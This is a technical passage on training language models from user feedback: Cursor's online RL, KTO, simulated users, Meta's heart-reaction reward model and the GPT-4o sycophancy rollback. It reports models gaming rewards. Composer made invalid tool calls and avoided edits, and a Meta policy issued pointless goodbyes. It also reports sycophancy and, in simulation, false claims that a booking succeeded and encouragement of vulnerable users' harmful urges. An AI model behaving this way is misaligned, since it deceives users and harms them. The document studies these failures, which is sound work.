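The reward can also combine scores from several reward models. If three models score a response 2.0, 1.8 and −1.0, the average is 0.93 and the minimum is −1.0, so using the minimum protects better against a response that only two of them overrate. The minimum doesn't correct an error that all three share. For example, three reward models trained on the same heart reactions will probably all overrate a warm goodbye.

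Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because the reward model learns from the kind of response the policy now writes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this with small models and a gold model in place of raters. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled pairs of its answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never quite disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third round.

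Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

The 2022 formula suggests a limit to how much fresh labels can help. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant, splitting a run into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality. This offsets some of the damage from unfamiliar responses but doesn't change $\alpha$, so the reward model's ordinary random errors still waste some of the optimization.

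Raters can label a new policy's responses before any user sees them. Without raters, a developer can get fresh labels only by releasing the policy or showing it to a small share of users.

### Learning from live reactions at Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, uses frequent releases to train its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays a suggestion. The user accepts it with the Tab key or ignores it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, contrasts this method with one that GitHub Copilot used in 2022. In Copilot, a separate small model calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead wanted to train Tab itself not to make bad suggestions.

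In the simplified version that Cursor gives, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance therefore earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Training pushes the model to make suggestions only when the chance is above 25%, without any separate predictor of acceptance. (The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.)

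The training algorithm estimates how to change the policy from

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ the suggestion and $R$ the reward. The average is over what the current policy does. After one update, the old suggestions come from a policy that no longer exists, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect reactions to it. A cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so even the shorter cycle covered about 25 million.

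The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the gain came mostly from interrupting users less often.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, so its users' reactions are harder to interpret than a press of the Tab key. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs automatic tests and releases the new version if nothing has got significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

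An A/B test of the improved Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. Nor does it say which reactions count towards the reward, how it weights them, or how it divides credit among the steps of a long task. It says only that part of the reward comes from the edits the model makes. If a language model judges whether a follow-up message expresses dissatisfaction, its mistakes enter the reward here too. The two behavioural measures in the table may also be part of the reward, in which case the test shows mainly that training increased what it rewarded.

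### Two ways Composer cheated

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. An invalid call therefore had an effective reward of 0, which is better than the average reward of, say, −0.5 for a real attempt at a very hard task. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

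The other fault was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it didn't write. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking a worse choice than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise that share, but didn't publish the new formula. Meta's predictors for its AI characters had the opposite fault and undervalued useful questions.

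In both cases, as with Tab, doing nothing earns zero reward and a poor attempt earns a negative reward. This is intended for unrequested suggestions, but it gives an agent an incentive to avoid a job it was asked to do.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in live training because real users are trying to get things done and will react badly to it. This applies only to failures that users notice and the reward counts. Live training didn't prevent either of these cases, and the fall in edits might even have looked like success on one measure, since a larger share of an agent's edits will persist if it makes only safe ones. Live data reflects the current policy, but the rule that converts users' reactions into rewards can be as wrong as any reward model.

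### Training directly on good and bad labels

A developer with single responses labelled good or bad can also skip the reward model and train the policy with *KTO*. For each response it calculates $r$, the logarithm of how much likelier the response is under the policy than under the starting model, and compares it with a reference value $z_0$, an estimate of the policy's overall KL divergence. The loss is

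$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] \text{ for a good response}, \qquad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] \text{ for a bad one}$$

If a response has 200 tokens, each 10% more likely than before, $r$ is about 19. With $z_0$ at 4, $\beta$ at 0.1 and both weights at 1, the loss is 0.18 if the user liked the response and 0.82 if not. Making every response more likely doesn't help, because $z_0$ rises as well.

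The curve flattens at both ends, so a response marked good whose $r$ is 60 below $z_0$ has only about 1% of the maximum pull on the policy. This is useful if the label came from a stray tap, but it also means that under KTO the policy learns little from correct labels on examples that are very hard for it to learn.

The weights $\lambda_D$ (for good examples) and $\lambda_U$ (for bad ones) compensate for unequal numbers of each. The paper recommends that the good examples' total weight be 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones, so with ten bad examples for each good one, a good example should count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. Llama-7B still did better with KTO than with DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. A version of Mistral-7B trained with KTO on one response per prompt won 63% of comparisons against reference answers, and the DPO version won 60%, a difference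 within the margin of error.

These figures don't apply to a log of hearts. If 0.1% of messages get a heart, each hearted message would need about a thousand times the weight of a message without one, far beyond what the paper tested. Messages without a heart also aren't reliably bad. KTO suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings much better.

### Learning from what users write next

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildChat conversations in two ways. In the first, when a user had asked for a change, the model revised its response accordingly, and the revision and the original became a pair for DPO. In the second, a language model summarised each user's preferences from earlier conversations. The model being trained then wrote 64 responses to a request, and a reward model scored them using that summary. The highest-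 and lowest-scoring responses became the DPO pair.

Ten people compared both versions' responses with the starting model's, and preferred the first version 72.6% of the time and the second 74.0%. They judged other people's conversations.

The revisions raised the win rate in an automatic evaluation by 23.4 points when a reward model filtered out poor pairs, but by only 2.5 points without filtering. One reason may be that Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones from Llama, so a complaint might not fit the response it was paired with. The second method depends on a reward model throughout. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, this method won 77.9% of comparisons, compared with 77.0% for the same training without any knowledge of the user. The summaries made more difference to personalisation, where the win rate, as judged by an LLM, rose from 52.7%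 to 61.0%.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use no reward model or labels. Their method relies on the model's ability to recognise a mistake once the user has pointed it out. It calculates the probability of each token $y_i$ in the original response twice, with and without the user's next message $o$ in the prompt:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

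Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive $A_i$ and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that the answer should have been one word. If the complaint lowers the probability of the extra word "water" from 50% to 5%, that word's $A_i$ is −2.3, and the policy learns to stop after "YES". When the user's next message is about something else, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so training changes the policy little.

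The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for containing feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones:

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, maths and code | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| Selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
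| Random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest but require no labelling. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and code, perhaps because a weaker model makes poorer use of the follow-up message. The method also can't distinguish a correction of a mistake from a new request, as with the vegan pasta recipe. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it doesn't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

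### Simulated users

Logged conversations contain no user reactions to the new policy's responses. A simulated user, which is a language model trained to act like a user, can predict these reactions, including both the user's next message and their satisfaction. The policy can then train on whole conversations before real users talk to it.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained user simulators on about 130,000 WildChat conversations in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026). The simulator writes a short private assessment, with a rating from 1 to 5, before each message. WildChat has no such assessments, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them for the training data by guessing from what users had said.

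The researchers compared simulated ratings with human ratings on 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. Ratings from a simulator with four billion parameters had a correlation of 0.38 with the human ratings, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size that was only instructed to act like a user. Simulators three and seven times as large did about the same (0.40 and 0.38).

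They then trained a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in conversation with the four-billion-parameter versions. The reward was either the simulator's own rating or a separate LLM judge's score. The last column shows how many items on task checklists the assistant satisfied.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 28.8% |
| Instructed only | LLM judge | 39.8% |
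| Instructed only | Its own rating | 40.5% |
| Trained | LLM judge | 41.1% |
| Trained | Its own rating | 41.4% |

Most of the improvement came from practising with a simulator, whichever one was used, and the differences between simulators were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The trained simulator's clearer advantage is that using its own rating took less than half the computation of using the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro also checked the answers, so the assistant may partly have learned to give answers that Gemini rates highly.

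A simulator is still a fixed predictor, and a policy can learn behaviour that gets high predicted ratings but that people wouldn't like. Cursor gives this modelling error as its reason for training on real users.

### Which method fits which product

| Method | Traffic needed | Delay of feedback it can bear | Do users see untested responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Enough past feedback to train a reward model | Any | Only ones the original policy could write |
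| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | The same, plus fresh labels as the policy changes | Days or weeks between rounds | Not until release |
| KTO, or learning from logged conversations | Thousands of labels or conversations | Any | Not until release |
| Live reactions | Very high and constant | Minutes to hours | Yes, with every update |
| Simulated users | Enough conversations to train the simulator | None during training | Not until release |

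Most companies have too little traffic for live learning. Even checking whether an update has raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 51% takes about 40,000 responses from each version, with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.11% in the share of responses that users heart takes about 1.6 million. Tab could collect that many in minutes, but a product with 10,000 conversations a day would need months, and would do better to pool its logs and train occasionally.

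A five-hour cycle also works only if users react well within five hours. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects future agents to work alone for several hours at a time, which would bring fewer but clearer reactions, since users would be judging finished work. If the useful signal is whether code survives for a month, the policy will have changed many times before the label arrives, so a reward model trained on older cases is the practical way to use that signal.

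The harm from a bad response can matter more than either. A poor code suggestion wastes a second, but wrong advice about a drug dose could injure someone before any feedback arrived. The developer of a medical product therefore shouldn't use patients to find out which new responses are bad. The developer could start with best-of-N sampling from a tested policy, using a small N, or train with simulated users, but would still need qualified people to check the answers before release.

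## A complete case of predicting heart reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues used heart reactions from the raw logs of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, to train policies, which they then tested live. Users can react to a message by holding a finger on it and picking a heart. About one message in a thousand gets a heart.

### Hearts and retention

To compare signals, the researchers used logistic regression to predict whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for how many prompts and image requests each user sent on that first day. When the share of messages a user hearted was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-ups and 7% lower for thumbs-downs.

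These differences are far larger than any training run could produce. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate, or the difference between a user who hearts one message in ten and one who hearts none. The most successful policy in the live test raised the heart rate by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and the effect shrank in proportion, the odds of staying would rise by about 0.02%. If 40% of users would stay anyway, about five more in 100,000 would stay. The regression is decent evidence that hearts come from satisfied users, but little reason to expect that collecting more hearts will keep more people.

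### The reward model

The training set had a million examples, of which 100,000 had received a heart. At one heart per thousand messages, finding that many takes about 100 million messages. Each example held up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the response and the label. The researchers took the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, replaced its output layer with one that gives the probability of a heart, and trained it with binary cross-entropy.

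Raising the share of hearts to 10% gives the model more positive cases to learn from, but it also changes the scale of the scores. The odds of a heart are 1 to 9 in the training set and 1 to 999 in the product, a difference of 111 times. If the model fits its training data well, a score $s$ therefore corresponds to a real probability $p$ given by

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{111}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

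A response with a real 0.1% chance of getting a heart reaction gets a score of 10%, and one with a 0.9% chance gets 50%. The responses stay in the same order, so the scores still work for choosing the best of several. To forecast the heart rate, the scores must first be converted back to real chances.

On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, the model had an AUROC of 0.85. The precision of that figure depends on how many of the conversations had a heart, which the paper doesn't report. If 10% had one, as in the training data, the margin of error would be about 0.02. At the natural rate, only five would have one, and the margin would be about 0.2.

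The correlation between score and response length was 0.10, so length accounted for about 1% of the variation in scores. This check seems to have worked, since the trained policies' responses changed in length by no more than 2%.

The model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, even though users often gave hearts to factual answers that they took to be correct. Han and colleagues concluded that the model would probably be useful only for improving tone or style. They also noticed that high-scoring responses were often emotional and often farewells, including one that ended with "know you're loved".

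The researchers tried to reduce the model's bias against valid refusals by using a small safety classifier to remove the examples that caused it. This helped only marginally, so they left the data largely unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward during policy training.

### The back-test on ten earlier models

Before training on the scores, the researchers tested them on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured when it tested those versions on users.

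Ten points leave some uncertainty. The usual way to estimate it is to transform the correlation so that its errors are roughly normal:

$$\operatorname{artanh}(0.95) = 1.83, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10-3}} = 0.38$$

The 95% interval on this scale runs from 1.09 to 2.57, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.80 to 0.99, so even the low end is strong. But the calculation assumes the ten models are unrelated, and successive versions of one chatbot probably have a lot in common. One unusual version could also account for much of the correlation, and readers can't easily judge this because the published chart has no numbers on its axes.

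A correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted changes are the right size. It would still be 0.95 if every predicted rise of 10% turned out to be a rise of 2%.

A more serious limitation is that none of the ten versions had been trained on the score. An ordinary chatbot mostly says goodbye when the user is leaving, so its farewells correlate with user satisfaction. A policy trained on the score can say goodbye even when the user isn't satisfied, and the back-test contains no example of this.

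Han and colleagues recommend using the score to block releases that would lower the heart rate, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. The back-test supports that use well, as long as the new version wasn't trained on the score. Their broader claim that they can predict how users will react to any new model needs more evidence.

### Three policies

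The policies started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Han and colleagues adapted a training framework that Xu, Helenowski and colleagues had developed at Meta in *The Perfect Blend* (2024). They set up three tasks, each with its own reward model and prompts. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from raters' comparisons, and the heart model scored responses to prompts from the product. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses and was trained on the one selected by score, with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point. A run took about 10,000 steps, or one to two days on 256 H100 chips.

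Only the weight on the heart reward differed between runs:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
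| Change in live heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The moderate policy's helpfulness score is 0.07 below the baseline's, and the aggressive policy's is 0.25 below. If these gaps were the same on every prompt, the helpfulness model would predict that raters prefer the baseline's response to the moderate policy's 52% of the time and to the aggressive policy's 56% of the time, which makes the first loss slight and the second noticeable. The paper describes the losses as 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because the zero point of a score trained on comparisons is arbitrary.

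Safety violations rose by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points. Tripling the weight on hearts didn't make violations more common, so part of the rise may be chance. With 1,000 test prompts, a rise of that size would be well within the margin of error, but the paper gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin. Its summary that the training maintained helpfulness and safety somewhat overstates the helpfulness results, and the paper doesn't report enough to establish the claim about safety.

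### Predicted and actual gains

Meta then randomly assigned users to the three policies, with at least a million prompts for each. The baseline's heart rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 hearts per million prompts. With the reported gains, the moderate policy would get about 1,097 and the aggressive one about 1,280. The 95% intervals for the gains are 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate policy and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one.

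These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta randomised by user, and one user may heart several messages. If everyone who reacted gave exactly two hearts, the margins would be 41% wider. The moderate policy's gain would then lie between −3% and 22%, so it could be chance. The aggressive policy's gain would lie between 15% and 41%, still above zero. In their later work on Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues avoid this problem by adding up each user's activity and calculating the margin from those totals.

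Han and colleagues report only that the live gains went in the direction the scores had predicted. Calculating from their tables, the average heart score rose by 18% for the moderate policy (0.0260 divided by 0.0221) and by 33% for the aggressive one. Both figures are higher than the actual gains of 9.7% and 28% but fall inside the intervals.

Over-optimisation would make the predictions too high, especially for the aggressive policy, which was trained harder on the score. But the aggressive policy achieved 86% of its predicted gain, while the moderate policy achieved only 55%. The intervals are too wide to conclude much from either shortfall.

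The changed scale also makes the comparison rough. When the score rises fivefold, from 10% to 50%, the real chance of a heart rises ninefold. If most of the gain came from a few very warm messages, the average score would understate it. A team with access to the individual scores could convert each one to the real chance of a heart before averaging.

The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts had been most common in the training data. The researchers read samples of the responses and ran a sentiment classifier on them, and found that the trained policies' responses were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

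### Why the policy kept saying goodbye

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In the logs, the user's decision to leave prompted both the chatbot's goodbye and the heart. A goodbye wouldn't earn a heart from someone who wanted to keep talking, but the reward model couldn't learn this, so it gave farewells high scores in general.

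The training design made this easy to exploit. According to the paper, only the heart model scored responses to prompts in the heart task, so nothing penalized a pointless goodbye there for being unhelpful. Each reward also applied to a single response, so the policy lost no reward for cutting off the next ten turns of a conversation.

The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The aggressive policy said goodbye most often when a prompt was unclear or gave no instruction. When a user typed gibberish, for example, it said goodbye, and it did so again each time the user typed more. Both heart-trained policies also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

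The paper reports visible reward hacking only in the aggressive policy, because the moderate one didn't repeat itself in this way, but its evidence suggests that the two differ in degree. The moderate policy used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many follow-up questions. In one sample, a user says hello and the moderate policy replies that it was nice chatting and to have a wonderful day.

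The word "bye" itself accounts for little of the increase in hearts. If messages containing it kept getting twice the average number of hearts, their rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses would increase the overall heart rate by about 2%, compared with the 28% that Meta observed. Most of the rest could be due to the warmer tone, or to other ways of closing a conversation that a search for "bye" doesn't find.

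Shorter conversations could also have contributed, because the heart rate is the number of hearts divided by the number of prompts. If people gave as many hearts as before but conversations became 10% shorter, the rate would rise by 11% without anyone being more pleased. Han and colleagues don't report conversation length or the number of returning users for the three groups, so we can't separate this effect from a real improvement in their test.

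### Making helpfulness a condition

The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the response also scores well for helpfulness. In its simplest form, with a threshold $\tau$, the reward would be

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{heart}}(x,y) & \text{if } r_{\text{help}}(x,y) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They expect a helpfulness model to penalize "bye" after a greeting but not when the user is clearly leaving. They left testing this to future work.

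The idea is close to what the training framework was built for. Xu and colleagues describe reward models that give high scores to needless refusals, and they require the policy to answer harmless requests before its score counts. They object to fixed weights because one setting can't suit every prompt. Weighting helpfulness at 90% and harmlessness at 10% may work for safe requests but lead to risky answers to dangerous ones.

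Choosing the threshold takes care because helpfulness scores aren't comparable across prompts. Xu and colleagues address this for rewards in general by comparing each response with a baseline response $\bar y$ to the same prompt, using $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y))$. A value of 0.5 means the two responses are equally good, so a team could require at least that.

The best available evidence for conditions over weights comes from a search product. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, trained a model that writes answers to searches on RedNote, a Chinese social platform. Their reward has two parts, which they multiply. One is a weighted average of qualities such as richness and conciseness. The other combines $m$ minimum standards, such as factual grounding and correct format, each with a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1:

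$$B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_i+0.01}{1.01}\right)^{1/m}$$

The multiplication improved six of the seven measured groups of qualities compared with a plain weighted sum of the same scores. Use of search evidence improved most, from 0.59 to 0.71, while basic answer quality fell from 0.991 to 0.988. However, the reward system used for training also produced these evaluation scores. In a live test, the model reduced repeat searches by 2.81%, but the comparison was with the existing production model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplication.

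The formula also becomes more lenient as standards are added. A response that completely fails the only standard keeps 1% of its reward, while a response that completely fails one of six standards and meets the other five keeps 46%. A team that wants to rule out premature goodbyes should give that condition its own multiplier instead of averaging it with others. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* instead maximises one objective while keeping the others above set minimums, and learns directly from comparisons.

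A condition can only block what the helpfulness model scores as bad. Han and colleagues found it important to give each reward model prompts like those it was trained on, and they trained their helpfulness model on general conversation, instructions and reasoning tasks. Its scores may therefore be a poor guide to when to end a companionship chat, which is where much of the gain in hearts came from.

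### What to check when repeating this work

1. **The signal.** Record where in the conversation each reaction falls. If many fall on the last message, compare those messages with other last messages, so that the reward model can't succeed just by recognising an ending.

2. **The reward model.** Add a goodbye or a compliment to ordinary responses and see how much the scores rise. Nie and colleagues compare how often features such as set phrases, emojis and formatting appear in high- and low-scoring responses, which could have exposed "bye" before any policy training. The test set also needs enough positive cases, and the team should report how many it has.

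3. **The back-test.** Plot the predicted change against the actual change for each model, with the numbers shown. Then train a small policy on the score and test it on a few users, since earlier models can't reveal how the predictions hold up under training.

4. **Policy training.** Count farewells, follow-up questions and other known habits in every saved version. Hiding a habit from the reward model may not be enough. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before scoring it, and the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 in 120 steps, because the policy copied them from earlier turns.

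5. **A second opinion.** Compare the score with another reward measure based on different data. In version 12 of Meta's character models, the reward model preferred the new responses 70.7% of the time on user traffic, but only 43.7% on internal traffic, and the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now advise keeping the preference rate under 65%. Version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and was still one of their most successful releases, with 57.3% on internal traffic, so a wide gap between the two measures may be a better warning than a high rate.

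6. **The live test.** Count hearts per user as well as per message, and measure conversation length and return visits. Calculate the margins from users' totals. For a signal this rare, a million prompts per policy is too few to measure a gain of 10% reliably, and the test should run long enough to show whether people who got a warm goodbye came back.

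## When users reward the wrong behaviour

The policy Meta trained on heart reactions kept saying goodbye partly because its reward model predicted hearts even from people who wanted to keep talking. More representative data could correct that kind of mistake, but it can't help when users approve of a bad response, as with the wrong tax deadline, and the reward model correctly predicts their approval.

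Developers can tell these two problems apart with a live test. If predicted approval rises during training but users' actual approval doesn't, the predictor is wrong. If both rise while the responses get worse by some other measure, such as accuracy or users' health, the feedback is misleading. The developer has to supply that other measure, because a thumbs-up for flattery looks the same in the log as a thumbs-up for good advice. Collecting fresh labels helps when a reward model is out of date, but here it would only confirm that users like the flattery.

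### Why people approve of bad responses

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists four reasons why feedback can favour harmful behaviour. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Reason | Example | Would the user change the rating later? |
|---|---|---|
| People like agreement | A user describes a quarrel and hears that the other person was at fault | Perhaps never |
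| They judge too soon | A chatbot supports putting off a visit to the dentist | Probably, once the tooth gets worse |
| They can't see what the system did | An assistant reports a flight booking that in fact failed | Yes, at the airport |
| They misuse feedback on purpose | A group gives thumbs-ups to insulting answers | No |

Deliberate misuse matters most on rare topics. Thirty coordinated accounts can barely shift the average of a million ratings, but they can outvote everyone else on a subject that gets 50 ratings a month. A developer can look for such groups and limit how much each account's ratings count. The other three reasons apply to honest users, so removing suspicious accounts won't address them.

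Agreement is the hardest of the four to correct. The resulting behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or good for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days. On Sunday night it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

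OpenAI then published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

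OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together the changes, including the use of thumbs data, may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believed they had weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

Neither post explains how OpenAI turned the ratings into a reward. The company may have trained a reward model to predict them, as Meta did with hearts, but it doesn't say so or give any weights. It is also unclear how new the signal was. The first post describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, while the second lists the reward based on them as an addition.

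Two changes can each pass when tested separately but fail when combined. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, the reward from user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one, and user feedback has 10% of the weight.

| Change | Candid answer's lead in the combined reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.70 |
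| User feedback gets 25% of the weight | 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 |
| Memory makes flattery twice as appealing | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.50 |
| Both | 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 |

Training still favours the candid answer after either change alone, but it favours flattery after both. OpenAI evaluates the combined model before release, but in April those evaluations did not reveal the problem. Its offline tests looked good, users in its A/B tests liked the new version, and no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of users' positive reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

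### What emerged later

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate updates down to a handful, including one called HH. In A/B tests, users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

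The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone had identified the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch.

The investigation is also more definite about the cause, reporting that after the rollback, OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits the May explanation but doesn't give the calculation. The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, included the restored version among those he had called too sycophantic.

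In December 2025, Sam Schechner and colleagues described a different signal in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on those choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because the model was popular. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump.

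The report is about GPT-4o in general and doesn't establish what role these comparisons played in the April update. Even so, better data may not solve the problem. Matched pairs judged by the person who wrote the prompt are about the cleanest preference data a product can collect, but that person can still prefer the flattering response.

OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training so that user feedback wouldn't have too much influence. But in a December 2025 memo, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

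### Training on users who reward harm

Williams and colleagues had tested for the danger in simulation the year before the update. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, talk to simulated users that rated its messages. They then used KTO to train the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated the cycle with the updated model.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the policy learned |
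|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket | Any reply that didn't admit the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | A good short-term experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

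The starting model almost always behaved well, except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour.

Every user in these runs rewarded harm, which is unrealistic for therapy-style talk. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy-style runs with only some users rewarding harm. The background descriptions of those users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the policy learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could still do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

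Average approval rates conceal this. Suppose that 90% of ordinary users would approve of good advice and 10% of harmful advice, and that the figures are reversed for the vulnerable 2%. A policy that gives everyone good advice gets approval from 88.4% of users, while one that gives harmful advice only to the vulnerable gets 90%. An A/B test would show a gain of 1.6 percentage points but not that one user in fifty was now being harmed.

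Standard tests didn't reveal the harmful behaviour either. The trained policies often scored about the same as the starting model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users rewarded harm, there was no difference in scores.

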